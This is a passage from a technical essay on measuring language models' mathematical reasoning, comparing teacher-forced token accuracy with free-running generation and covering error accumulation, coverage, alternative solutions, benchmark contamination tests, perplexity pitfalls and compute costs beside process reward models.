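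We can use these results to estimate a teacher-forced score. In a graph with five paths, each with five nodes including the centre, the model always gets the centre right, has a 20% chance of guessing the next node, and looks up the other three. Its expected token accuracy is 4.2/5, or 84%, but it reaches the goal only 20% of the time. With ten nodes per path, the token accuracy rises to 92% and the success rate stays at 20%. Longer solutions therefore raise the score of a model that only guesses which path to take.

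Bachmann and Nagarajan also concluded that easy later tokens can stop a model from ever learning to plan during training. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that this conclusion was too broad. Similar small transformers learned the task with standard teacher forcing after minor changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the earlier path nodes during training. Hiding nodes forces a model to look several links ahead, which is part of what the first decision requires. These changes worked less well on larger graphs. Frydenlund's results concern what models can learn, so they don't change the calculation above for a model that hasn't learned to make the first decision.

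Written mathematics has the same structure wherever one decision determines many later tokens, as in the quadratic problem described earlier. Scoring the decisive tokens separately is much more informative than averaging them with all the tokens that follow.

The working in a solution can also give away the final answer, which often just repeats the last number in the working. *The Readout Shortcut* tested how far small models depend on that number, using 500 grade-school problems and three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. When the models generated their own working, they gave the right final answer at least 99% of the time if the last number in the working was the correct answer, and between 0.4% and 3% of the time if it was not.

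The researcher then altered working that had originally led to right answers:

| Working supplied to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B, right answers | Llama-3.2-1B, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate numbers wrong, result correct | 100% | 99% |
| Intermediate numbers correct, result replaced by a wrong number | 8% | 8% |
| Intermediate numbers correct, result removed | 40% | 18% |

In the second condition, both models copied the wrong number more than 90% of the time. They could sometimes finish the calculation themselves, as the third condition shows, but they rarely did when there was a number to copy. The third model, Gemma-2-2B, copied the wrong number less often (57%), and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rejected it at least 70% of the time. Copying is therefore most common in small models, and these experiments don't show how large current models behave.

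If the reference ends with "80 − 64 = 16. Answer: 16", the second 16 tests whether the model can copy the first, so the tester should leave it out of the score.

### What happens when the supplied text goes away

Few studies run the same model on the same questions with and without teacher forcing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for model editing, which means changing a fact that a model has learned without retraining the whole model. It found that editing methods with a reported success rate of about 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under more realistic conditions. But the two conditions differed in the prompt, the use of teacher forcing, the point where the answer stopped, and the way it was marked.

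Yang, Sun and colleagues also changed these one at a time, using 3,000 questions, the model Llama-3-8B and five editing methods. The table gives the average over the five methods:

| Prompt | Teacher-forced, share of tokens matched | Free, share of tokens matched | Free, marked by a judge model | Free, judged, model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97.1% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 29.8% |
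| Question with instructions | 80.5% | 61.3% | 54.5% | 34.4% |

Removing teacher forcing lowers the score by 4 points when the prompt contains only the question and by 19 points when it also includes instructions. The drop is largest for methods that were already weak. With instructions, GRACE falls from 41.2% to 3.6%, while ROME falls only from 93.0% to 85.1%.

The stopping point matters even more with the bare question. In the first three columns, the program cuts the answer off at the length of the reference. When the models could continue, they often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. The guarantee described above has this gap because a test that never scores the end of the text can't detect a model that fails to stop when it should. The answers in this study were short facts, so the study measures how much teacher forcing can inflate a score but isn't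 direct evidence about long derivations.

For longer tasks, Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long text from the effect of errors in it. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of the seven models in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

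To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. When the history was all correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from the length of the text, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect here. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, including for these large models. They call this self-conditioning, because a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones.

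Teacher forcing gives the model correct previous steps. If a model does worse after its own mistakes, its teacher-forced score estimates how well it performs before it makes one, and the product rule built on that score doesn't describe what happens afterward.

However, self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that generate reasoning before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to get the task right instead of continuing a pattern. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh, without referring to earlier answers in their reasoning. Removing earlier turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that reply without reasoning first, which supports the second explanation.

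Thinking also let models do much longer calculations in a single reply. GPT-5, released in 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which under the product rule would require about 99.99% accuracy per number. Simple accumulation of errors is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for the best models now than the older literature suggests.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports a related weakness in solving whole problems. When a model continued from the first 30% of a failed attempt, its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.3%. After the researchers trained it on prefixes of failed attempts, it solved slightly more problems from the start (52.9% in one version) and lost only 3.3 points when given a failed prefix. But the trained models also gained slightly less from correct prefixes. A method can therefore improve free-running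 accuracy while making a model slightly worse at using the correct steps that teacher forcing provides.

### Supplying more of the correct derivation

A test can fall between full teacher forcing and free-running generation if the tester supplies part of the correct derivation and lets the model finish. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Classroom Final Exam* with university problems in physics, mathematics, engineering and other subjects. They divided each instructor's solution into units, each consisting of a sub-question and its answer. A language model proposed the divisions, and people checked them. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash only on the 126 of 305 text problems that it had failed to solve, which had about 11 units each.

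Gemini 3 Flash answered most units of the text problems correctly 80% to 90% of the time when it was given the problem, all the earlier units and the next sub-question, even though it couldn't solve the problems itself. The product rule leads us to expect roughly this, since at 80% to 90% per unit the chance of getting 11 in a row is between 9% and 31%. The sub-questions also make the test easier than ordinary teacher forcing, because the model doesn't have to decide what to work out next.

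Gao and colleagues then gave the model increasing amounts of the solution and asked for the final answer. Sub-questions with their answers always helped more than sub-questions alone, especially around the middle of a solution. A single sub-question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long list of sub-questions without answers. They conclude that the model mainly struggles to produce correct intermediate results and use them in later steps, rather than to work out which questions to ask.

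This is plausible, but the comparison's design partly favours answers. An intermediate result can remove several hard steps at once, and a late one may almost state the final answer. The experiment also covers only one model, and only its failures. Running it on solved problems too would show how much lower the unit scores are when a solution is going to fail.

Supplying a prefix can also make a model look worse than it is, if the tester then forces an answer too soon. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) compares letting a model continue from an unfinished solution with adding a phrase that makes it answer at once. The forced answer was often wrong even though the model would have reached the right one by continuing. In 59% of these failures, the forced answer was only one or two characters long. For thinking models, the gap between the two methods fell below 5 points once the prefix contained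 70% of the reasoning. The answer-probability scores in the previous section use the same kind of interruption, so a low probability early in a solution doesn't mean that the steps so far are bad.

### Why average loss can fail to predict success

Some testers use cross-entropy instead of token accuracy because it takes the model's probabilities into account, but it has a similar weakness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* that cross-entropy is an average, while success over several attempts depends on how often the model assigns almost no probability to a good solution.

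They measure this with the coverage profile. Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ a solution from the training data, $\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability in the data and $\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ its probability under the model. Then

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

If each problem has only one solution, this is the share of problems where the model gives that solution a probability of $1/N$ or less. The model may well fail these problems even with $N$ attempts, so a lower value is better.

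An invented example shows how the loss can mislead. Two models attempt ten problems, each with a single correct solution:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 0.01 on all ten | 0.5 on nine, $10^{-30}$ on one |
| Average loss per solution | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Expected problems solved, 1 attempt each | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Expected problems solved, 10 attempts each | 1.0 | 9.0 |
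| Expected problems solved, 1,000 attempts each | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Model A has a lower loss than model B but solves far fewer problems until the number of attempts is very large. The coverage profile reflects this change, falling from 1 at $N = 10$ to 0 at $N = 1{,}000$ for model A, while it is 0.1 at both values for model B.

Chen and colleagues observed the same conflict while training models on a graph reasoning task. The loss, relative to its best possible value, kept improving throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well for a small number of attempts, but coverage was the better predictor for a large number. In that case, choosing the version of the model with the lowest loss led to a worse model.

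The loss isn't useless. Chen and colleagues prove that a low enough loss over whole solutions guarantees good coverage:

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D}{\log(N/e)}$$

Here $D$ is the model's expected loss per solution above the minimum possible, and it usually grows with the length of the solution. An excess of only 0.1 per token adds up to 50 over 500 tokens, and the bound then gives no guarantee for any realistic number of attempts. The paper's main result is more encouraging: ordinary next-token training tends to improve coverage faster than the loss alone would suggest. A model can therefore be better or worse at solving problems than its average loss implies.

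They also note that most tokens are nearly certain given the preceding text, and only a few are "pivotal", like the first node after the centre in a path-star solution.

### Reading the two scores together

A teacher-forced score becomes much more useful beside a free-running score on the same problems. The four combinations suggest different explanations and different follow-up tests:

| Teacher-forced | Free-running | Likely explanation | Next test |
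|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can take the steps and put them together, or it recalls the solution | New versions of the problems |
| High | Low | Errors accumulate, or the model misses a few decisive tokens | Supply more or less of the correct solution |
| Low | High | The model uses other wording or another valid route | Score against a different reference solution |
| Low | Low | The model lacks the skill | Test single steps |

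*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to find out what a model loses when researchers remove some of its layers to make it smaller. After losing layers, a Qwen model did badly at writing out arithmetic. One possible explanation was that small errors were building up during generation, so the researchers also tested whether the model could predict a single answer digit. Accuracy on that test fell from 96% to 37%, and further training brought it back only to 74%. Free-running generation was less accurate at every stage, as one would expect if errors build up, but most of the decline came from the model's reduced ability to do arithmetic.

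The opposite pattern appears when a model can follow a solution but not yet write one. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) calls these abilities "can continue" and "can produce", and warns that ordinary fine-tuning curves are evidence only of the first. In Verma's example, the free-running accuracy of a model that counts objects in pictures rose from about 78% to 100% after about 127 steps of reinforcement learning. Verma does not report the model's teacher-forced accuracy, so the example illustrates the distinction but does not measure the gap between the two abilities.

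When the teacher-forced score is high and the free-running score is low, a tester can start with the first missed token, since the equivalence proof shows that greedy decoding leaves the reference there. The tester can put the model's own choice in that position, let the model continue freely and check the final answer. If the answer is right, the miss was only a difference in wording or a valid alternative. If it is wrong, the tester can restore the reference token and let the model continue again. A right answer then suggests that the miss caused the failure, while another wrong answer means that the model also has trouble later in the solution.

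## What else raises or lowers the score

A model's score can fall because it would have solved the problem another way, or rise because it has seen the solution before. Neither effect is much evidence of how well the model reasons. Some of these influences are large enough to change which of two models scores higher.

### Other valid solutions

The equation $x^2 - 6x + 5 = 0$ has two standard solutions. One completes the square:

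- $(x - 3)^2 = 4$
- $x - 3 = 2$ or $x - 3 = -2$
- $x = 5$ or $x = 1$

The other factors the left-hand side:

- $(x - 1)(x - 5) = 0$
- $x = 1$ or $x = 5$

Suppose a model usually solves quadratics by factoring, but the reference solution completes the square. After "(x −", the model predicts 1 and the reference has 3. After "(x − 3)", the model predicts another opening bracket and the reference has the exponent. The exponent makes the reference's method clear, so the model probably gets the rest right. If each symbol is one token, the model scores 25/27, or 92.6%, and passes two steps out of three. Against the factored solution it would score 100%. The first miss is on a number, so it looks just like a calculation error.

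*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) gives some idea of how often a correct solution differs from the reference. The researchers trained small models to write proofs in Lean and tested them on 400 problems. Lean accepted 52 of the proofs, but eight of these differed from the reference, so an exact comparison would have wrongly failed 15% of the valid proofs. The models had practised on similar proofs, so a general-purpose model writing in English would probably differ more often. On Putnam problems, however, Gulati and colleagues found that most of the solutions by OpenAI's o1-preview followed roughly the same path as the reference. Differences in wording may therefore cause more misses on those problems than differences in method.

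One remedy is to score the model against several references and keep the best result. Mathematics forums can supply the alternative solutions. For *OMNI-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) took some of their problems from a forum where users post solutions, and kept only those with at least three answers that agreed. Forum solutions need checking, though. Human annotators kept 888 of the 1,100 forum problems that had passed the automatic filters. Extra references also raise every model's score, so comparisons are fair only if all the models are scored against the same set. No set covers every valid solution, since a solution with four independent calculations can present them in 24 orders.

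Another remedy is to count only the results of calculations. In the example, the model that tends to factor would probably get all five results in the other solution right. But this rule no longer tests whether the model can choose a method, because the correct prefix already shows the method. It also still counts some harmless differences as errors. If the reference is the factored solution and the model would list the larger root first, it predicts 5 where the reference has 1.

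A tester can also rewrite all the references in one format and first show the model a few solved examples in that format, which mainly helps it match the references' conventions. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Aquila2-34B, a model whose developers had accidentally trained it on the entire test set of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The official solutions put four hash signs before the answer, but the model always predicted "The answer is" instead. A few examples would probably fix this kind of mismatch, but they wouldn't make the model choose the same method as the reference.

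### Familiar style

Gulati and colleagues scored six models both before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Their published figures show that the score can fall while problem solving improves:

| Model | Right answers, before | Right answers, after | Teacher-forced accuracy, before | Teacher-forced accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.717 | 0.634 |
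| Gemma-7B | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.784 | 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 4.0% | 6.9% | 0.779 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 9.6% | 11.5% | 0.770 | 0.758 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.3% | 5.8% | 0.748 | 0.738 |

Teacher-forced accuracy fell for five of the models and rose for none, although three of them solved more problems. A version of DeepSeek-Math-7B with further reinforcement learning solved 8.6% of the problems, more than twice as many as the original, but its score was only 0.740. Gulati and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have changed how the models write. The same explanation probably applies to instruction tuning, which shifts a model from continuing published solutions to explaining in its own way. Comparing models at the same stage of training is therefore safer.

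The author of the reference matters too. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on different solutions to the same collection of competition problems. Some were written by people and the rest by a larger model of the same family, Gemma-2-27B-IT. The loss at the very start of training is close to the cross-entropy that a tester would measure under teacher forcing, because the small model has learned almost nothing from the solutions yet. The last column converts each loss into a typical token probability:

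| Solutions | Starting loss | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.86 | 42% |
| Model-written, right final answers | 0.57 | 57% |
| Model-written, wrong final answers | 0.58 | 56% |
| Model-written, deliberately flawed throughout | 0.59 | 55% |

The deliberately flawed solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas, yet the small model predicted them far better than correct solutions written by people. Changing the author changed the loss by 0.29, while replacing mostly sound reasoning with nonsense changed it by only 0.02. Some of the 0.29 difference may come from using two models of the same family. Even so, the average loss over all tokens was almost useless here for distinguishing correct solutions from flawed ones.

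Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found a similar gap between people and models. They collected 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems and had various language models write another 224 imitating students. Experts marked the errors, and the researchers split the faulty passages into steps. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then read each passage up to the end of each step and predicted the next token. For each passage, the researchers recorded the highest probability it gave to any token that appeared in the following step. The average was 0.327 for the models' passages and 0.110 for the students'. When the researchers rewrote the students' steps in a standard style, the students' average fell to 0.060.

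These figures cover only passages with errors, and a model may well be right to assign a low probability to a student's mistake. The measure is also quite different from step likelihood because it uses only one prediction per step. Mao and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they measured the perplexity of whole steps, and when they used two other models instead of Qwen3-8B. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly well supported, but its size may be different for correct references.

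Rewording also had little effect in the other study. Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details, and the perplexity fell by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. Human and model solutions probably differ mostly in which steps they show and in what order, which paraphrasing doesn't change.

A tester who uses one model's solutions as references favors that model and related models. Human-written references avoid this, although they lower every score. If only model-written references are available, the tester can take them from several unrelated models and check whether the ranking stays the same.

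### Recall of the problem or its solution

If a model's training data contains the test problems or their solutions, the model can score higher without any reasoning. The standard way to detect this contamination uses nearly the same calculation as teacher-forced accuracy.

Xu and colleagues join each problem to its solution, pick five random starting points in the text, and have the model continue from each one by greedy decoding. A continuation counts if its first $n$ tokens, usually five, match the text exactly. Let $c_{ji}$ be 1 if the model's teacher-forced prediction at position $i$ of example $j$ is a hit, and 0 otherwise. Greedy decoding reproduces a passage exactly when every prediction in it is a hit, so for $S$ examples with $K$ starting points $t_{jk}$ each,

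$$\text{n-gram accuracy} = \frac{1}{SK}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \prod_{i=t_{jk}}^{t_{jk}+n-1} c_{ji}$$

With $n = 1$ and a starting point at every token of the solution, this measure is essentially token accuracy. A high score can therefore be evidence of ability or memorization, depending on what else the tester knows.

To check whether a model has already seen a benchmark, Xu and colleagues compare its score on the original with its score on three paraphrased copies. In their example, a model gets 38.47% of five-token passages right on the original and 21.52% on the copies, a relative drop of 44%. Some drop is normal, because a paraphrase is less familiar in style as well as in content. They therefore compare the drops on the benchmark's training and test problems. A much larger drop on the training problems suggests that the model has seen those. If it has seen both sets, or neither,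 the drops are about the same.

Single examples can be more revealing. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, reproduced all five sampled passages in 223 GSM8K training examples, and in 67 training and 25 test examples from the MATH benchmark. Each passage has five tokens, so the model had to get 25 tokens right per example. A model with 75% token accuracy and independent misses would do that less than 0.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues sampled at most 3,000 examples from each set, so such a model would be expected to succeed on at most about two per set. Real misses cluster, so the chance is somewhat higher, but 223 examples are still hard to explain this way.

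The rate can also be very low. On Omni-MATH, Gao and colleagues applied the same test to ten models and flagged at most 31 problems (0.70%) for any model. The model with the most flags, Qwen2.5-MATH-72b-instruct, solved fewer than half of its flagged problems. Exact recall therefore probably had little effect on that benchmark's 2024 results, though the test wouldn't detect a model that reproduced the idea of a solution in different words.

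Later studies test instead whether a model has memorized the problem statement. A model can't work out the exact wording of the rest of a question by reasoning, so an exact completion suggests recall. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and its continuations contained the right answer for 53.6% of all the problems, without it seeing the whole question. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly.

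Some questions have endings that a model can guess without having seen them before. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested seven models on problems from the 2026 AIME, which was held after all seven had been released. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, because many AIME problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n". Given 40% or 60%, they completed none. A looser test, which accepts any close overlap in wording, flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left.

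To remove such cases, Anand counted a problem only if models from other families did badly on it. The rate fell from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 6–10% to below 2% for the five models outside its family. A similar correction would work for token accuracy, by measuring how much better a model does than unrelated models on the same tokens. It would remove credit for easy tokens and stock phrases, but also for any reasoning that all the models can do.

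A lack of recall doesn't prove much either. Two of the models Anand tested showed almost no recall, even though they were built on Qwen2.5-Math models, including the one that completed 54.6% of MATH-500. Further training may have removed the exact wording while leaving some of the benefit of having seen the problems.

Teacher forcing also allows a check for memorization that takes almost no extra computation. The same pass predicts the tokens of the problem, which the score normally ignores. If a model predicts the end of the question unusually well, compared with other models and with its own predictions on newer problems, it may have seen the problem in training, and its score on the solution is suspect.

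Contamination doesn't always improve results. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared proofs by five models for 88 university-level problems whose solutions are available online and 126 whose solutions aren't. The difference was tiny and not statistically significant. But the models wrote their own proofs, and graders marked the mathematics rather than the wording. A teacher-forced score would probably be more sensitive to recall, because remembering the exact words raises it.

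### New problems and changed numbers

The most direct control is to use problems that nobody had published when the model was trained. Wu and colleagues generate random arithmetic expressions of any length, so there is almost no chance that a model has seen a particular one. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 models fell steadily as these expressions grew longer, with no sign of memorization. New competition problems are more interesting, but it is less certain that a model hasn't seen them. Anand notes that similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems were online before the contest.

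Another option is to change the numbers in an old problem. Gulati and colleagues wrote programs that do this for 100 Putnam problems. In one, a question about the points in a grid from 0 to 2011 becomes the same question for a grid from 0 to 4680, and the last line of the solution changes from

$$2012 + 2011 + 2011 + 2010 + 2009 = 10053$$

to

$$4681 + 4680 + 4680 + 4679 + 4678 = 23398.$$

A model that has memorized the original solution may still predict most of the words in the new version, but it will get the new total wrong unless it can add the numbers. Comparing the two versions token by token is therefore more informative than comparing their averages. Only 37 of the 100 problems have changed numbers, but the other 63 have new variable names and wording with the same answer, so a model that has memorized the answer can still use it.

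To test how well the changes work, Gulati and colleagues deliberately trained a model on the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on those problems and from 12% to 33% on the changed versions. The changes removed most of the benefit of memorization. Some of the remaining gain may be learning, since a model trained on a solution can apply the same method to new numbers.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination test to a version of GSM8K that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operators, and reports no contamination signal. On the unmodified MATH benchmark, four small models scored between 26% and 71%, compared with about 15% for the baseline, an older model called Pythia-1.4B.

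Changing the numbers can also make a problem harder. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the numbers in GSM8K larger, turned them into decimals or wrote them in binary. The accuracy of OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. The whole drop can't be attributed to lost recall, because binary decimals are hard for anyone. A fairer test keeps the new numbers about as difficult as the old ones, for example by changing the price of a child's ticket in the museum problem from 7 to 8.

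### Recall of common phrases

A model may never have seen a problem and still predict a token because it often follows the preceding words. Li and colleagues developed a test for this called STIM. At each position, they take the model's 20 most probable tokens $v_1, \ldots, v_{20}$ and count how often each one follows the same preceding words $w$ in the training data. If $p_j$ is the model's probability for $v_j$ and $f(w v_j)$ is the count, the local memorization score is the rank correlation

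$$\rho\big(\{p_j\}_{j=1}^{20},\ \{f(w v_j)\}_{j=1}^{20}\big)$$

A value near 1 means that the model ranks the candidates in almost the same order as their frequencies. In one example, a model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score at the "5" was 0.81, which suggests that the model was following a common phrase instead of counting. Two other scores use words from the problem and from earlier in the solution instead of the words just before the token.

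For GSM8K problems, the local score was the highest of the three at 67% of the wrong tokens. One of the three scores must be highest even when all are low, so this doesn't mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors. Better evidence is that the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token.

Li and colleagues also found that correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower ones on problems with unusual numbers. Common patterns therefore help a model on familiar problems but cause errors on unfamiliar ones, so a teacher-forced score on a familiar benchmark probably includes some hits that come from these patterns. A tester could calculate STIM at every scored token and separately report the hits that word frequencies don't explain, but this requires a searchable copy of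 the training data, which few developers provide.

### Confidence

Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show this with a model that chooses between two options. Suppose that it is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its choice a probability of $1 - \gamma$. The logarithm of its perplexity is

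$$L = -a \log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log \gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has $L = 0.50$. A more accurate model, right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.999, has a worse score of $L = 0.69$. Its rare mistakes raise $L$ sharply because it gave the correct option a probability of only 0.001. At that confidence, it would have to be right about 93% of the time to match the first model's $L$.

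The effect also appears in trained models. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of the length used in training, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On much longer strings, copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. This is a concern for reasoning tests, which often use problems harder than those in the training data.

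Counting top predictions avoids this problem, because a uniform change in confidence doesn't alter the order of the candidates and so doesn't change token accuracy. However, a model that narrowly prefers 21 to 28 gets the same score as one that is certain of 21. If the tester wants to keep the probabilities, it helps to adjust each model's overall confidence on separate solutions first. In the example, lowering the better model's confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 would reduce $L$ to 0.33, and that model would then correctly rank ahead.

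Token accuracy shares perplexity's other weakness, which is that an average can hide a decisive mistake. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a transformer of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of one bit sequence, it will copy some other long strings wrongly with almost the same perplexity. A string it copies wrongly can differ from one it copies correctly by a single bit.

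### Long thinking traces

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try and abandon approaches, correct themselves and recheck results that were already right. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) allowed models up to 31,000 tokens per problem when generating solutions to train on. A reference solution usually contains only the successful route, so it is very different from what these models normally write.

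It is hard to decide where to put the reference when a model has been trained to think before answering. If the tester puts it where the model would start thinking, the model may predict "Wait" or "Let me check" after a correct step and score lower for checking its work. If the tester puts it in the final answer and leaves the thinking empty, the style fits better, but the model has to work without its usual thinking. If the tester lets the model think first, it may solve the whole problem before the scored text begins. The score then partly measures whether the model can copy from its own thinking, and the test requires more than one pass over the text.

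A thinking trace used as the reference may contain mistakes that its author later corrected. Suppose the reference is "4 × 7 = 21. Wait, that's wrong. 4 × 7 = 28. Check: 7 × 4 = 28." A model that correctly predicts 28 the first time is marked wrong there and gets two of the three results. A model that would make the same mistake as the author could get all three. The last 28 is also easy to copy, so models will tend to score higher on traces with many repeated checks.

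A tester can avoid this by scoring only the steps that remain in the final solution. *Boule or Baguette?* separates the two measures for formal proofs. A trace counts as executable only if Lean accepts every step, including those in abandoned branches, while a proof counts as valid if its final version works. A program can identify the abandoned branches in a formal proof, but in ordinary prose a person or another model has to decide which steps were abandoned, and "wait" doesn't always mean that the previous step was wrong.

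The mismatch may not always be large. In the Omni-MATH tests described earlier, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained on long thinking traces, did about as well without thinking first as its base model, Qwen2.5-14B. But those tests included only positions where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was uncertain, so they would have left out any position where it gave a high probability to stopping and checking its work.

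## What it costs beside verifier models

Gulati and colleagues proposed teacher-forced accuracy as a way to examine reasoning with little computation. It needs far less computation than sampling many continuations or prompting a large judge model, but about as much as running a process reward model of the same size. Compared with a process reward model, it saves on labels, training and hosting, though writing reference solutions can offset some of those savings.

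### Computation for one solution

A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add about 1% for a 500-token text and a typical 7-billion-parameter model. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those $N$ counts only the parameters in use.

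Take a reference solution with ten steps of 50 tokens, and ignore the problem statement. A forced pass with a 7-billion-parameter model takes

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 500 = 7 \times 10^{12}$$

operations, or 7 trillion.

A tester without a reference solution could have the model finish the solution eight times after each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. In a 500-token solution with ten steps, about 450 tokens remain after the first step and none after the tenth. The average is 225, so the model writes about 8 × 10 × 225 = 18,000 tokens. The tester could instead prompt a judge model with 70 billion parameters, which reads the 500 tokens and writes 1,000 of its own.

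| Method | Tokens processed | Operations | Relative to a forced pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pass, 7 billion parameters | 500 | 7 trillion | 1 |
| Process reward model, 7 billion | 500 | 7 trillion | 1 |
| Judge model, 70 billion | 1,500 | 210 trillion | 30 |
| Eight continuations per step, 7 billion | 18,000 | 252 trillion | 36 |

The large multiples depend on these choices. With two continuations per step, the ratio is 9, and a judge with 7 billion parameters would need only three times as much compute as the forced pass.

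The difference in time can be larger still, because a model reads much faster than it writes. To process a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. In a forced pass, it fetches them once and applies them to all 500 tokens together. When the model writes, each token needs its own pass, so the chip fetches the weights 500 times. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A chip that can fetch 2,000 gigabytes and perform 300 trillion operations per second needs at least 0.02 seconds to read the solution and at least 3.5 seconds to write one of the same length, although the number of operations is the same.

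A server can narrow this gap by generating many texts at once, since each fetch then serves all of them. In principle, it could generate all the continuations in the example in parallel in a little over three seconds.

### The fair comparison

Like a teacher-forced pass, a process reward model reads a fixed text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to predict a single token after each step, marking it as correct or not, so one pass over the solution scores every step. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) timed several such models on 500 solutions to MATH problems, one solution at a time. The fastest 7-billion-parameter model took 34 seconds, or about 0.07 seconds per solution. A teacher-forced pass with a model of that size should take about as long, because the computation is nearly the same.

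A process reward model judges a solution that the tested model must first write, which is the slow part. Teacher forcing skips this step because it uses an existing solution. But a tester who also wants the free-running score has to generate solutions anyway, which removes this advantage.

A verifier also requires somebody to label steps, train the model on the labels and keep a second set of weights in memory. A tester who downloads a finished verifier needs only the memory and the extra pass, so teacher-forced accuracy saves the most in subjects for which nobody has trained a good verifier.

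### What step labels cost

PRM800K, a collection of human step labels, shows how much human labor a verifier can require. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality-control items and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If each label took 30 seconds, labeling the full set, before removals, took about 9,000 hours.

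Much of the effort went into making the labels useful. Before the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. In an early phase, labellers compared several versions of each step and spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. Later they read one complete solution at a time and stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers that their current reward model rated highly, since these revealed the model's mistakes. In a smaller experiment, each label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

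Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Teacher-forced accuracy has that bias, whereas the labels made it possible to credit other valid methods. A verifier trained on the labels, picking one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, chose one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting.

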